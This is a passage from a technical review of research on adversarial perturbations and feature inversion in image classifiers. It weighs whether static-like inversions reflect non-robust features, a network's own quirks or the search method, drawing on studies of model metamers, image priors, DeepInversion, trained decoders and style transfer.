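Nakkiran also built a dataset with no predictive patterns that a small change could reverse, so such patterns cannot explain a classifier's fragility on it. Each image is all black (pixels at −1) or all white (pixels at +1), plus noise of up to 0.1 per pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A classifier that averages the pixels would withstand a change of up to 0.9 in every pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel, or half a percent of the difference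 between black and white, was then enough to flip its answer on almost every test image.

The network had to fit roughly 1,000 wrong labels on images nearly identical to correctly labeled ones, so its prediction had to change over very short distances. After one pass through the training images, it had not yet fitted the wrong labels and was still robust.

Nakkiran's attack targeted the network's output rather than its representation. If the representation behaves in the same way, an inversion that starts from a white square could match the representation of a black square and still look white. Overfitting alone could then produce static-like inversions, since the classes are easy to tell apart by eye and the data would contain no hidden pattern for the search to find. Engstrom and colleagues note that networks do not become fragile on this dataset without label noise or overfitting.

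### How much of an ordinary perturbation is shared

Crawford and colleagues use their test on retrained copies of a network to measure the mixture in perturbations that an ordinary search produces. They average the class probabilities of four such copies and, for an image x and its perturbed version x′, compute

score = distance between the copies' answers to x and x′ / average distance between their answers to ordinary images of the two classes

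The distance is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. A score of 1 means that the copies' outputs differ as much between x and x′ as between two ordinary photographs from the two classes. A score near 0 means that the perturbation fooled the attacked network but barely changed the copies' outputs. Crawford and colleagues call such cases adversarial bugs.

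The table gives their results for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, with scores only for perturbations that succeeded. It also includes a network trained with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which searches for weights whose loss stays low even when the weights change slightly.

| Limit per pixel value (of 255) | Standard: accuracy under attack | Standard: scores below 0.10 | SAM: accuracy under attack | SAM: scores below 0.10 |
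|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.5% | 64.3% | 79.1% | 27.8% |
| 3 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 7.5% | 16.2% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 0.7% | 3.8% |
| 8 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

With the standard network, bugs are common among the smallest perturbations and almost absent among the largest. Crawford and colleagues conclude that a bug often requires a smaller change than a real feature, but that gradient searches tend to find real features when larger changes are allowed. This partly addresses the worry about the size of Nakkiran's perturbations, since bugs do not seem to need a large change.

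The low scores at the smallest limit may overstate the number of bugs. A very small change in a real feature can change the class of a photograph that the network finds ambiguous, and the copies' answers would then also change only slightly. But the results with SAM suggest that ambiguous photographs probably don't explain all the low scores. At the smallest limit, SAM cut the share of scores below 0.01 from 23.1% to 0.5%, while the average length of change needed to fool the network through the shared features stayed at 0.38. Adversarial training raised that length to 1.61. SAM therefore seems to remove bugs but leave the features as fragile as before.

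This suggests a way to test what causes the noise. If quirks of the individual model cause most of it, inversions of a SAM-trained network should be easier to recognize than those of an ordinary one. If non-robust features cause it, SAM should make little difference.

The figure of 0.38 also helps in judging the original relabeling experiment, which limited perturbations on CIFAR-10 to a length of 0.5. This was usually enough to change shared features, but the length needed varied between images with a standard deviation of 0.21, so some of those perturbations may have been mostly bugs.

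Crawford and colleagues found another difference by applying the random flips, crops, small rotations and color changes used in training. With ordinary perturbations of up to 16 steps per pixel value, the network still gave the target class 95.1% of the time. With Nakkiran's kind, it did so only 3.9% of the time and went back to the original class in 85.7% of cases. Quirks apparently depend on the exact position and value of the pixels, unlike features learned from augmented photographs.

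Because all the copies have the same design and training images, the score would wrongly count a quirk of the design, or an accident of the training set that every copy memorized, as a feature of the data. Crawford and colleagues also note that bugs and feature-based perturbations probably lie on a continuous spectrum.

They applied the same score to the robustified dataset. A network trained on it in the standard way had only 2.0% accuracy at a limit of 8 steps, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. Most of the successful perturbations changed patterns that the copies shared, so non-robust features had evidently come back. Only 9.6% of the perturbations scored below 0.10, too few for bugs to explain the gap.

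Crawford and colleagues then inverted this network, and the results looked like the starting images, as they do with an ordinary classifier. The network's training images had shown their subjects clearly, so visible content in training images is not enough to produce recognizable inversions. The researchers suggest that robust features are themselves built from many non-robust ones, which standard training can pick out again.

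### Inversions that other networks do not recognize

All of this concerns perturbations of photographs. Feather and colleagues ran the closest test on inversions. They call an inversion that starts from noise a "model metamer", after the term in color science for physically different lights that look the same to a person. A model metamer produces nearly the same activations in a network as its target photograph, though the two look different to a person.

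They used ten standard visual networks, five of them trained on larger datasets. They kept an inversion only if the network put it in the same category as the photograph and its activations matched the photograph's more closely than those of a million random pairs of images matched each other, on each of three measures. Guessing among the 16 categories would be right 6.25% of the time. In an earlier laboratory version of the task, people had identified 88.8% of ordinary photographs.

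Feather and colleagues found no reliable pattern in people's mistakes at the late layers, where people did little better than guess. Inversions of four self-supervised networks, which learn from unlabeled images, were about as hard to recognize at the final layers, so the poor recognition did not depend on training with labels. A preference for texture over shape did not explain it either, because training on images with altered textures, which makes networks rely more on shape, did not make the inversions easier to recognize.

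Feather and colleagues then showed each network's inversions to all the others. Other networks generally failed to recognize late-layer inversions of a standard ResNet-50. Across 219 layers of the visual networks, how well people recognized the inversions correlated strongly with how well other networks did. Feather and colleagues conclude that networks have idiosyncratic invariances, meaning that each ignores some changes to an image that neither people nor other networks ignore.

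This counts against a simple version of the hypothesis, in which the static consists mainly of patterns that every classifier learns from photographs. If that version were right, other classifiers should recognize the static even though people cannot.

Adversarial training made inversions easier for both people and other networks to recognize. Training with random perturbations of the same size did not make them easier for people. Feather and colleagues infer that adversarial training removes some of the invariances peculiar to a network, whereas under the hypothesis it removes fragile but predictive features. The results of Crawford and colleagues suggest that it could do both, since their adversarially trained network was better protected against small bugs and its features took a larger change to alter.

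A network's robustness does not predict very well how recognizable its inversions are. Across 26 visual networks the correlation was 0.73, but most of it came from the gap between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks it was 0.31 and not statistically significant. With so few networks, there could be no relationship or a fairly strong one.

Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet, an older network. One filters out fine detail before it reduces the resolution of its internal maps, and the other begins with fixed filters modeled on the visual cortex. The two were about equally robust, but inversions of the first were much easier to recognize. Most of this advantage was at the intermediate layers, so it is weaker evidence about the penultimate layer.

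Robustness and recognizable inversions are logically distinct, so a network could have either one without the other. A robust network gives the same answer to images that look the same to people. Recognizable inversions require the converse, that images with the same representation look to people like the same kind of thing.

### How a network can learn from images that others do not recognize

Other networks mostly fail to recognize inversions started from noise, yet a network trained on such inversions reached 45.60% accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs. The first finding comes from Feather and colleagues, who used larger photographs and did not train networks on their inversions. The second comes from Ilyas and colleagues, who do not report how other standard networks classify theirs. The difference in images may explain some of the conflict. The explanations below are interpretations under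 which both findings could be true.

A network can respond to the crab patterns in an inversion and still fail to recognize it as a crab, because the starting noise also produces activations in every network. The search has to cancel these activations in the network it inverts. How it cancels them depends on that network's weights, so another network would still react to the noise. A network trained on such images could learn to ignore it.

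A weak pattern can also be useless for recognition but easy to learn. Suppose that a feature used by all networks lies, on average, 3.2 standard deviations from zero in photographs, on one side for crabs and on the other for dogs. In the inversions it averages only 0.1 standard deviations toward the correct side, because the inverted network's classification depends mostly on patterns that only it uses. An existing network that uses the feature would label 54% of the inversions correctly, barely better than guessing.

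In a training set of 50,000 inversions, however, the difference between the class averages would be 0.2, about 22 times its standard error. A new network could easily learn which side corresponds to "crab". Using this feature alone, it would be right 99.9% of the time on real photographs, where the feature has its full strength. Its actual accuracy would probably be lower, because it would also learn the private patterns, which don't help with photographs.

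On this view, the static mixes patterns shared between models with patterns peculiar to one, and the peculiar ones dominate. Some evidence for this comes from inversions that match several networks at once. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, started from faint noise and took ten steps to match one network, ten to match the next, and so on for 40,000 steps. A pattern that works for only one network should help little in such a search.

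Inverting four standard convolutional networks of different designs together produced recognizable late-layer images with some remaining noise, while inverting a single network did not. The researchers report that networks classifying the combined inversions had an average late-layer accuracy of 41.9%, compared with less than 20% in most of their earlier experiments. They judged by eye whether the images were recognizable to people. Their late layer was 80% of the way through each network, where more visible information may survive than in the penultimate layer. Combining standard vision transformers did not produce recognizable images.

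The result supports the idea of a private component, but it fits poorly with the claim that predictive patterns look like noise. All four convolutional networks had standard training, so they should share many non-robust features. The search could have matched all four with invisible patterns, producing static that other networks would classify the same way, but it produced visible objects. A defender could reply that the search had no effective limit on the size of its changes, so it could add visible and invisible features together. But when Lukas and colleagues limited the change to about 8 steps per pixel value, networks often misclassified the results. Small changes to a noise background apparently don't transfer the class well between networks, although small changes to photographs often do.

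*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) reports a related result, using a gradient-free search to find very different images that a network responds to in the same way. For the late layers of a standard ResNet-50, other networks recognized these images far more often than they recognized gradient-based inversions, even though the images were further from the original photograph. A standard network therefore responds in the same way to some images that other networks also recognize, but gradient descent from noise tends not to find them.

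### Whether people respond to the same patterns

The hypothesis treats non-robust features as patterns that networks use and people cannot see, but people may respond to them slightly. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. They used perturbations made to fool several networks at once, which should favor patterns the networks share over those peculiar to one.

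In the most carefully controlled experiment, participants saw two copies of the same photograph, such as one of an omelet, with no time limit. One copy was perturbed toward "cat" and the other toward "truck". Participants had to choose the more catlike picture in some blocks and the more trucklike one in others. Both questions used the same images, so a general preference for the sharper or less distorted copy could not explain why participants would consistently choose the copy perturbed toward the class they were asked about.

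Participants tended to make the same choices as the networks. Even when no pixel value changed by more than 2 steps out of 255, their choices matched the perturbation on 52% of trials, against 50% for guessing. This difference, measured with 389 participants, is small but statistically reliable. The choices of a network not used to make the perturbations matched on 85.3% of trials. The effect on people grew with the size of the perturbation and averaged about 6 percentage points above guessing across all sizes tested, up to 16 steps.

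People might be weakly sensitive to the same non-robust features, or they might be responding to faint traces of ordinary visible ones. Veerabadran and colleagues found some evidence for visible structure. Participants preferred perturbations made with self-attention networks (the family that includes vision transformers) to those made with convolutional networks. The self-attention perturbations contained more edges, and the difference in edge strength between two perturbations weakly predicted which image people chose, with a correlation of 0.16. Either way, "invisible" is only approximately right, because a pattern can be too faint for people to notice and still influence a forced choice.

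Images that look like static are a harder case. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to guess how a machine would label images made to fool it, including some that resembled television static. People agreed with the machine more often than chance. But Dujmović and colleagues (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that the agreement was weak and varied greatly between people and images. It seemed to come from educated guesses based on superficial features such as color, helped by the limited choice of answers. When they controlled for these factors, agreement fell almost to chance.

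People seldom agreed with the machine label, even when several networks confidently gave an image the same one. Such images therefore fit the hypothesis better than most of the inversions that Feather and colleagues tested. But agreement between networks does not show that the patterns predict anything in real photographs. People performed near chance on inversions when they saw each image for 300 milliseconds and chose from 16 options. Asking them which of two static-like inversions looks more like a dog, with no time limit, would be a more sensitive test of whether they can see anything in the images.

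## Whether the picture shows the classifier or the search method

Researchers can get recognizable pictures even from standard classifiers by changing only the search, so the static must come partly from the way the search works. This counts against step 3 of the argument, which is that a search without an image prior shows what the classifier's representation responds to.

### The case against image priors

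Ilyas and colleagues object that a prior hides patterns that a standard classifier uses to predict the class. The 1,024-pixel example shows how this could happen. Its two classes differ by irregular specks of 0.2 per pixel, and the plain search recovers them exactly. Restricting the search to changing whole blocks of 4 by 4 pixels would act as a crude smoothness prior.

The signs s_i rarely cancel completely within a block, so the search can still match the target's representation by brightening blocks with more positive signs and darkening those with more negative ones. A typical block has to change by about 0.8, and the total length of the change rises from 6.4 to about 26. The prior removes the specks but adds visible patches, which are about 16 times as strong as the difference between the real classes averaged over such a block (about 0.05).

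Engstrom and colleagues say that inversions made with a prior or a second network are "not fully faithful to the model". They also point out that priors help less than one might expect at the penultimate layer. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) applied several such techniques to GoogLeNet, a standard classifier. The pictures were attractive, but the units of the penultimate layer still did not seem to stand for meaningful ideas.

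*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) recommends using as weak a prior as possible, because it is hard to tell what a prior learned from photographs has added to a picture.

### One representation, many images

The argument that the picture reflects the search method starts from the fact that many images share a representation. An image that exactly matches all 2,048 entries of ResNet-50's representation can still vary in roughly 148,000 independent directions. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) describes the same problem in activation maximization, where many images produce a high activation and an unconstrained search often returns an unrealistic one.

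If the representation is linear, R(x) = Ax, gradient descent returns the matching image closest in pixel distance to the starting image x₀. Each step adds a weighted sum of the rows of A to the image, so anything in x₀ that has no effect on R stays there. Something similar happens in real networks. *VITAL* (2025), which proposes a new visualization method, notes that irrelevant areas of the picture hardly change during the search and remain essentially noise. It suggests covering them with a transparency map.

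The choice of the closest image also affects which patterns the search adds. Suppose that the representation has a single entry,

r = c + 3f

where c is the strength of a coarse pattern, such as the outline of a crab, and f is the strength of a fine texture. A change of 1 in either takes the same pixel distance. Across photographs, c and f vary independently, with standard deviations of 10 and 1. The outline then accounts for 92% of the variance of r.

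To raise r by 10, a search on the pixels raises c by 1 and f by 3, so the texture supplies 9 of the 10 units. If the search instead measures c and f in standard deviations, it raises c by about 9.2 and f by about 0.3, so the outline supplies nearly all of the increase. Both searches use the same classifier and match the target exactly.

The pixel search finds the smallest change in the image, while the rescaled search finds the smallest change relative to how photographs normally vary. The pixel search favors non-robust features because the hypothesis defines them as features that a small pixel change can reverse. It can return mostly texture even when texture accounts for only 8% of the variation in the representation.

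Real networks are not linear, so a search may also have several separate solutions. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (Mordvintsev, Pezzotti and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with the function (z² − 1)², which has minima at z = 1 and z = −1. Which minimum gradient descent reaches depends on where it starts. The set of starting points that lead to a given minimum is its basin of attraction. Describing an image by something other than its pixel values can enlarge some basins and shrink others without changing the objective.

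Some of the static probably comes from the layout of the network's layers. Many layers compute their outputs from small windows of the image, and with a stride of 2 each window starts two pixels after the last. If the windows are three pixels wide, every second pixel in a row belongs to two windows and the others to one, so in two dimensions a pixel can belong to one, two or four. The gradient at a pixel sums the contributions of all its windows, so its size tends to vary across the image in a regular grid.

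Olah and colleagues think that strides and pooling (which merges neighboring activations) are an important source of the high-frequency patterns in unregularized pictures, though they say they don't fully understand these patterns. Such patterns need not have anything to do with the class being pictured. But a robust ResNet-50 has the same strides as a standard one, so strides alone cannot explain why only the robust one gives recognizable inversions.

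### Random shifts and rotations

Moving the image slightly before every step can suppress the static. Olah and colleagues shifted it by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels, choosing each amount at random. A pattern then builds up only if it raises the objective in most of these positions.

Averaging over shifts weakens fine patterns most. Suppose a unit responds to stripes at one exact position, and its response is averaged over all whole-pixel shifts of up to 8 pixels in either direction. Stripes that alternate from one pixel to the next keep only about 6% of their effect, because every odd shift reverses them. Stripes that repeat every 64 pixels keep about 89%. A fine texture can still survive if the network responds to it wherever it appears.

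This method's prior assumes that a real feature survives small movements. The prior contains no information about crabs or dogs, so a claw in the picture must come from the classifier. A fine pattern that disappears is harder to interpret, because it might have been an accident of the search or something the classifier uses.

Photographs that activate the same feature can help to show whether a picture reflects the model or the search method. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) visualizes features in diffusion models. With weak regularization, one feature appeared as a muddy texture, a little like a crowd. Stronger random transformations turned it into a cable-like structure, which also appeared in the dataset examples for that feature. The weaker regularization had therefore given the more misleading picture, but this is a single feature from a model that is not a classifier. The paper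 also tested adding noise during the search, which improved some pictures and made others worse.

### Searching by frequency or resolution

A second method describes the image as a sum of waves of different frequencies, its Fourier components, and searches over their strengths. In photographs, the strength of a wave is roughly proportional to 1/f, where f is its frequency. Olah and colleagues rescale the components so that all frequencies have equal energy. If the component x_f equals z_f / f and the search adjusts z_f, a step of plain gradient descent changes x_f in proportion to 1/f². Relative to a search on pixels, this speeds up changes to a wave with one cycle across the image 10,000 times more than changes to a wave with 100 cycles.

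This search can still produce any image, and the objective has the same minima as before, but the search takes a different path. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether the new path reaches the same result sooner or leads to a different one. The ordinary search was still improving after very many steps, which suggests slow convergence. But the new coordinates reduced high-frequency patterns even without any other regularizer, which suggests that they also influence which solution the search reaches.

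Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, search at several resolutions at once. They write the image as

x = ½ + ½ · tanh( Σ enlarge(P_r) )

where P_r is a small picture of r by r pixels, r ranges from 1 to 224, and each picture is enlarged to full size before the sum. The tanh function keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. Gradient descent adjusts all the small pictures together.

This favors coarse patterns because of how the gradients add up. In the simplest kind of enlargement, each pixel in the 7-by-7 picture becomes a 32-by-32 block, and its gradient is the sum of the gradients for the 1,024 pixels in that block. If those gradients are equal, the whole block changes 1,024 times as fast as it would in a search on individual pixels. If they alternate in sign, they cancel, and only the finer pictures can produce the pattern.

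Fort and Whitaker applied this to CLIP models, taking 100 steps and adding random shifts and pixel noise. In one comparison, a search on the pixels alone gave the usual noise-like pattern. Randomly changing the image and using three CLIP models together gave some structure, and adding the different resolutions gave a coherent picture. Using three models was only marginally better than using one, although some CLIP models worked badly for no obvious reason.

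They also reconstructed photographs from the 512 numbers that CLIP computes for each. Two reconstructions of the same photograph had the same main objects, layout and colors but different details. The method has no example photographs to copy from, so the shared content must come from CLIP. The smooth shading and natural balance of frequencies probably come more from the search method.

Fort and Whitaker agree with Ilyas and colleagues that noise-like patterns are also predictive. In their account, both natural pictures and such patterns can match a given representation, and the search method determines which kind results. The prior does not eliminate every odd solution. For instance, they had to penalize similarity to the phrase "Optical Character Recognition" to keep the search from producing images that contained the requested subject as written text.

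The main results are for CLIP, which was trained on captions and may preserve more of the visible scene than a network trained on class labels. They show that a network can produce static under one search method and a recognizable scene under another, but they leave open whether the penultimate layer of a standard ResNet-50 holds as much visible detail as CLIP does.

### Statistics stored in the classifier

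Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019), in *Dreaming to Distill*, worked with ordinary classifiers and took most of their prior from the classifier itself. Many networks contain batch-normalization layers, which rescale activations and store the average and variance that each channel had during training. Their method, DeepInversion, starts from Gaussian noise and looks for images that the classifier assigns to a chosen class and that also reproduce these stored values:

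minimize over x: L(x, y) + P(x) + α · Σ ( ‖μ_l(x) − m_l‖ + ‖σ²_l(x) − v_l‖ )

Here L is the classification loss for class y, and P is a weak penalty on rough or extreme pixel values. The sum runs over the layers l, where μ_l and σ²_l are the averages and variances for a batch of generated images, and m_l and v_l are the stored values. The comparison has weight α.

To measure what the images contained, Yin and colleagues trained a new network to copy the original network's class probabilities on them. They then tested the new network on real CIFAR-10 photographs:

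| Search objective for the training images | VGG-11, copied by VGG-11 | ResNet-34, copied by ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Classification loss only | 13.55% | 13.61% |
| With the pixel penalty | 36.59% | 29.98% |
| With the stored statistics as well | 84.16% | 91.43% |
| With a further term for variety | 90.78% | 93.26% |
| Original network, for comparison | 92.34% | 95.42% |

The last addition rewards images on which the original network and its copy disagree. By then the copies were within about two points of the originals, and the CIFAR-10 images showed recognizable animals and vehicles.

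The stored statistics describe the training photographs as a whole and do not record which class any activation came from, so the difference between a generated horse and a generated car must come from the classifier's weights. The statistics are already part of the classifier, which uses them on every image it labels, although one could call them a learned prior because they came from photographs.

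If the static had already produced ordinary averages and variances at every layer, adding these statistics to the objective would have made little difference. The large improvement therefore suggests that the plain search drives the inner layers into states that photographs rarely produce. This agrees with Olah and colleagues' view that the high-frequency patterns activate neurons in ways that do not occur in real life.

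The 13.6% figure is far below the 45.60% that Ilyas and colleagues got by training on static, probably because these images only had to score highly for a class, as in the experiment with perturbed noise.

### Trained decoders

Dosovitskiy and Brox instead used a decoder, a second network that turns representations back into pictures without a search. During training the decoder receives the representation of a known photograph, and its weights change so that its output comes closer to that photograph. It can then produce a picture from a new representation in a single pass.

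A decoder returns a typical photograph for a given representation, while the pixel search returns a match close to its starting image. If an inversion looks like static but has exactly the same representation as a crab photograph, a decoder for that layer must produce the same picture from both, because it receives only the representation. The same representation can therefore appear as static or as a crab, depending on the method.

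In *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis*, Rojas-Gomez, Yeh and colleagues (2021) trained decoders of the same design for standard and robust classifiers. They measured reconstruction quality by PSNR and SSIM. PSNR is in decibels, and an increase of three decibels means about half the squared pixel error. SSIM measures structural similarity and equals 1 for identical images.

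| Classifier and training of the decoder | PSNR, standard | PSNR, robust | SSIM, standard | SSIM, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, pixel error only | 17.56 | 19.90 | 0.454 | 0.505 |
| AlexNet, pixel, feature and realism terms | 15.06 | 17.23 | 0.307 | 0.358 |
| VGG-16, pixel and feature terms | 18.35 | 21.06 | 0.466 | 0.538 |
| WideResNet-28-10, pixel and feature terms | 17.38 | 22.14 | 0.59 | 0.81 |

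The WideResNet results are for CIFAR-10 and the others are for ImageNet photographs. The robust classifiers were consistently easier to decode, by both PSNR and SSIM. The gap was largest for the WideResNet, where the squared error for the robust classifier was roughly a third of that for the standard one. But the images decoded from the standard classifiers were not noise. A decoder for a standard AlexNet had a better SSIM (0.307) than a pixel search on a robust AlexNet (0.181), although the search had a better PSNR.

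When Rojas-Gomez and colleagues trained AlexNet against increasingly strong attacks, PSNR rose from 13.12 for the standard network to 15.5 at an attack limit of 2, but only to 15.61 at a limit of 4. SSIM peaked at a limit of 2. In the same study, an older and larger decoder by Dosovitskiy and Brox, made for a standard network, reached an SSIM of 0.417, higher than the 0.358 of the new decoder for a robust AlexNet. The design of the decoder can therefore matter as much as the robustness of the classifier.

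These decoders used earlier layers than the inversions in question. The AlexNet layer still has a 6-by-6 map of the image with 256 channels, and the WideResNet layer has 40,960 values for an image of 3,072. Decoding well from these layers does not guarantee decoding well from a penultimate layer, which usually no longer records where things are in the image.

Decoders can also add details that the representation doesn't record, such as sand beneath a crab if most photographs with that representation show it. Tests on unfamiliar images limit how much a decoder can rely on such additions. When Rojas-Gomez and colleagues enlarged the images tenfold, reconstruction quality from decoders trained at the usual size fell from 15.06 to 13.10 decibels with the standard AlexNet but rose from 17.23 to 23.96 with the robust one. The standard decoder therefore seems to depend more on conditions like those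 in its training.

### How the regularizer changes the verdict on a network

*Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues, 2021) compared three kinds of search on the same networks. The first used no prior. The second combined several of the techniques described above, including smoothing, frequency space and small transformations. The third rewarded images that looked different from the target but had representations close to the target's.

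Each search started from noise. Nanda and colleagues then used LPIPS, an automatic measure of visual similarity, to find how often the result was closer to the target than to the starting noise. The table gives these percentages, averaged over four versions of LPIPS:

| Network | No prior | Image prior | Reward for looking different |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, standard | 0.0 | 21.1 | 1.3 |
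| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, robust | 63.3 | 79.0 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16, standard | 0.0 | 21.9 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16, robust | 0.3 | 41.4 | 1.0 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, standard | 0.0 | 16.3 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, robust | 51.0 | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, VGG16, standard | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet, VGG16, robust | 55.5 | 55.5 | 11.0 |

Adversarial training barely improved VGG16's CIFAR-10 score in the first column but nearly doubled the score in the second. Almost every network would look equally bad if judged by the third column.

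The exact values aren't very reliable, because the four versions of LPIPS often disagreed by tens of percentage points on ImageNet. When people made the same comparison for searches without a prior, they chose the target for 99.5% of the robust ResNet-50's images and 5.3% of the standard one's. Even for the robust VGG16 on CIFAR-10, people chose the target 38.8% of the time. The contrast between standard and robust training is therefore clearer in people's choices than in the LPIPS results.

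The third column matters for the claim by Engstrom and colleagues that, for a robust classifier, images may have to look alike to have similar representations. For robust networks, Nanda and colleagues found images that matched the target's representation but looked nothing like the target. Since LPIPS is a neural network, a search that optimizes against it could exploit its weaknesses and make it rate images as dissimilar without changing their appearance much. But the example pictures from Nanda and colleagues look entirely different from the target. Robust classifiers evidently have unrecognizable matches too, though an ordinary search seldom finds one.

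The image prior failed in the opposite direction when the target was random noise. It suppressed the target's fine detail, so the search could not reconstruct it. People could still judge the results of the search without a prior. Nanda and colleagues therefore recommend leaving out the prior when comparing networks, since it also tends to overstate how much a network's representation agrees with human perception.

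### Why VGG works better for style transfer

The dispute over VGG tests whether non-robust features are what spoils the pictures. It began with style transfer, which repaints one image in the style of another. A gradient search changes the image so that its activations match those of a content image in one respect and those of a style image in another. To capture style, the usual method records how strongly pairs of channels respond together, in what is called a Gram matrix:

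G_ij = Σ_k F_ik · F_jk

where F_ik is the activation of channel i at position k. The sum discards positions, so it retains textures and brushstrokes but not the layout of the scene.

Style transfer had long worked well with VGG and badly with newer networks such as ResNet. Nakano (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Neural Style Transfer*, noticed that VGG was also the architecture that learned least from the ResNet-50's perturbations in Ilyas and colleagues' relabeling experiment. He reasoned that if VGG picks up fewer non-robust features, matching its activations should produce changes that make more sense to people.

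He tested the idea by replacing a standard ResNet-50's weights with those of a robust one, leaving the rest of the program unchanged. The results were much better and at first glance looked as good as VGG's. He judged them by eye, picking the best output for each network after trying several settings, but the two ResNets differed only in their weights.

Mordvintsev and colleagues had already made style transfer work on a non-VGG network without adversarial training, by searching in frequency space and applying random transformations. Nakano suggested that the transformations weaken or destroy non-robust features, which forces the search to use robust ones. For example, a small rotation leaves a floppy ear recognizable but might destroy an invisible pattern.

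Later measurements by Crawford and colleagues cast doubt on this. Random transformations rarely undid ordinary perturbations but usually undid those that exploited the quirks of one network. The transformations may therefore remove such quirks more than they remove non-robust features. The question is not settled, because the perturbations tested were larger than some that a search might use.

Nakano himself doubted that robustness explained VGG's success. In published comparisons, VGG was only slightly more robust than ResNet, and AlexNet was more robust than VGG but was not known for good style transfer. He thought adversarial training might be masking the real cause. The robust ResNet also left more grid-like artifacts than VGG did, especially when the search began from noise. He suspected that strides or max pooling caused the artifacts and considered them a separate problem from robustness.

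Engstrom and colleagues replied that style transfer does work with AlexNet, provided that one uses its early layers. They also found that the network used for the content hardly matters, while the one used for the style matters a great deal. Since style transfer mostly uses early layers, they measured the robustness of each layer separately instead of that of the final prediction:

R(f) = average over x₁ of [ max over x′ near x₁ of ‖f(x′) − f(x₁)‖ ] / average over x₁, x₂ of ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖

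The numerator shows how far a small change to an image can move the layer's output, and the denominator shows how far apart the outputs for two different images usually are. A low value means the layer is robust.

By this measure, the first few layers of VGG and AlexNet were almost as robust as those of the robust ResNet. Engstrom and colleagues then took the style from one layer at a time. Style transfer worked with the early layers of VGG and AlexNet but failed with their later, less robust layers. With the robust ResNet, even the last layer alone transferred some style. This answers Nakano's doubt about overall robustness well, but it doesn't establish that robustness is the cause, since early and late layers of VGG also differ in how much detail they preserve.

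Mordvintsev and colleagues had listed other possible causes. VGG's large size might let it keep information that other networks discard, or the other networks might lose spatial detail by shrinking their feature maps too quickly. Mordvintsev's group itself suspected that checkerboard patterns in the gradient made the search harder.

Wang, Li and Vasconcelos (2021), in *Rethinking and Improving the Robustness of Image Style Transfer*, blamed residual connections, which add a block's input to its output. They started from the finding that VGG gives comparable results with random weights. An untrained VGG has learned no features, so its success cannot come from learning better ones.

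They removed and added parts of untrained networks to find the cause. Removing the residual connections from a ResNet greatly improved its results, and further changes brought it close to VGG. Putting the connections back into this VGG-like network eliminated the gains.

Their explanation concerns how activations grow with depth. A residual block computes

F_l = ReLU( B(F_{l−1}) + F_{l−1} )

where B is the output of the block's own layers and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. A large activation in F_{l−1} therefore carries over to the next layer unless B happens to be strongly negative there. After many blocks, a few very large activations dominate the Gram matrix, and the search reproduces the few patterns behind them and neglects the rest of the style.

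Wang and colleagues tested a remedy that leaves the network unchanged. They passed the activations through a softmax function, which reduces large peaks, before computing the losses. In a study with 30 online participants per comparison, people preferred a pretrained ResNet's output with this smoothing to its output without it 83% of the time, and to an ordinary VGG's output 67% of the time. Smoothing made almost no difference to VGG's output.

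A pretrained ResNet contains the same non-robust features with or without the softmax, so good style transfer does not require removing them. But this does not rule out an explanation based on robustness in the sense of Engstrom and colleagues, because R(f) measures only sensitivity, and an untrained layer's design can make it very sensitive. Peaked activations might be one cause. The evidence from untrained networks counts against the stronger idea that style transfer fails on ResNet because the network has learned predictive patterns that people cannot see.

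Residual connections are unlikely to explain noise-like inversions. VGG16 has none, yet its standard version scored zero on ImageNet with every kind of search in the comparison by Nanda and colleagues. Wang and colleagues also tried to reconstruct photographs from a middle layer of a pretrained ResNet, starting from a random image. Smoothing raised the PSNR only from 27.9 to 28.3 decibels, so the peaks had done little harm to the reconstructions. VGG's advantage appears to be mainly in style transfer and the earlier layers.

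### What a search without a prior can establish

When an unregularized search succeeds, the resulting image has nearly the same representation as the target, regardless of why gradient descent found that image and not another. If the image is also close to the photograph the search started from, the representation is sensitive to a small change in the pixels. This remains true even if a different search produces a recognizable picture.

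Comparing two networks can establish more. When the same search, from the same starting image, produces noise with one set of weights and a recognizable crab with another, the weights must cause the difference. Engstrom and colleagues and Nakano both ran this kind of comparison. Their experiments show that adversarial training changes which images the search reaches, although other matching images may exist for both networks.

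A noise-like inversion does not show that the representation lacks visible content. DeepInversion and the trained decoders recovered such content from standard classifiers, though mostly with help from layers before the penultimate one. A noise-like inversion also does not show how heavily the classifier relies on invisible patterns, or whether those patterns predict the class.

Step 3 therefore holds only in a weaker form. A search without a prior tends to reveal the patterns that change the representation most for a given change in the pixels. Ilyas and colleagues are still right to warn that priors hide such patterns. But a recognizable picture can also be faithful to a standard classifier, as long as its activations match and its content does not come from the prior. It shows other patterns that the same classifier responds to.

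## Whether the noise is made of unfamiliar patterns or fragments of familiar ones

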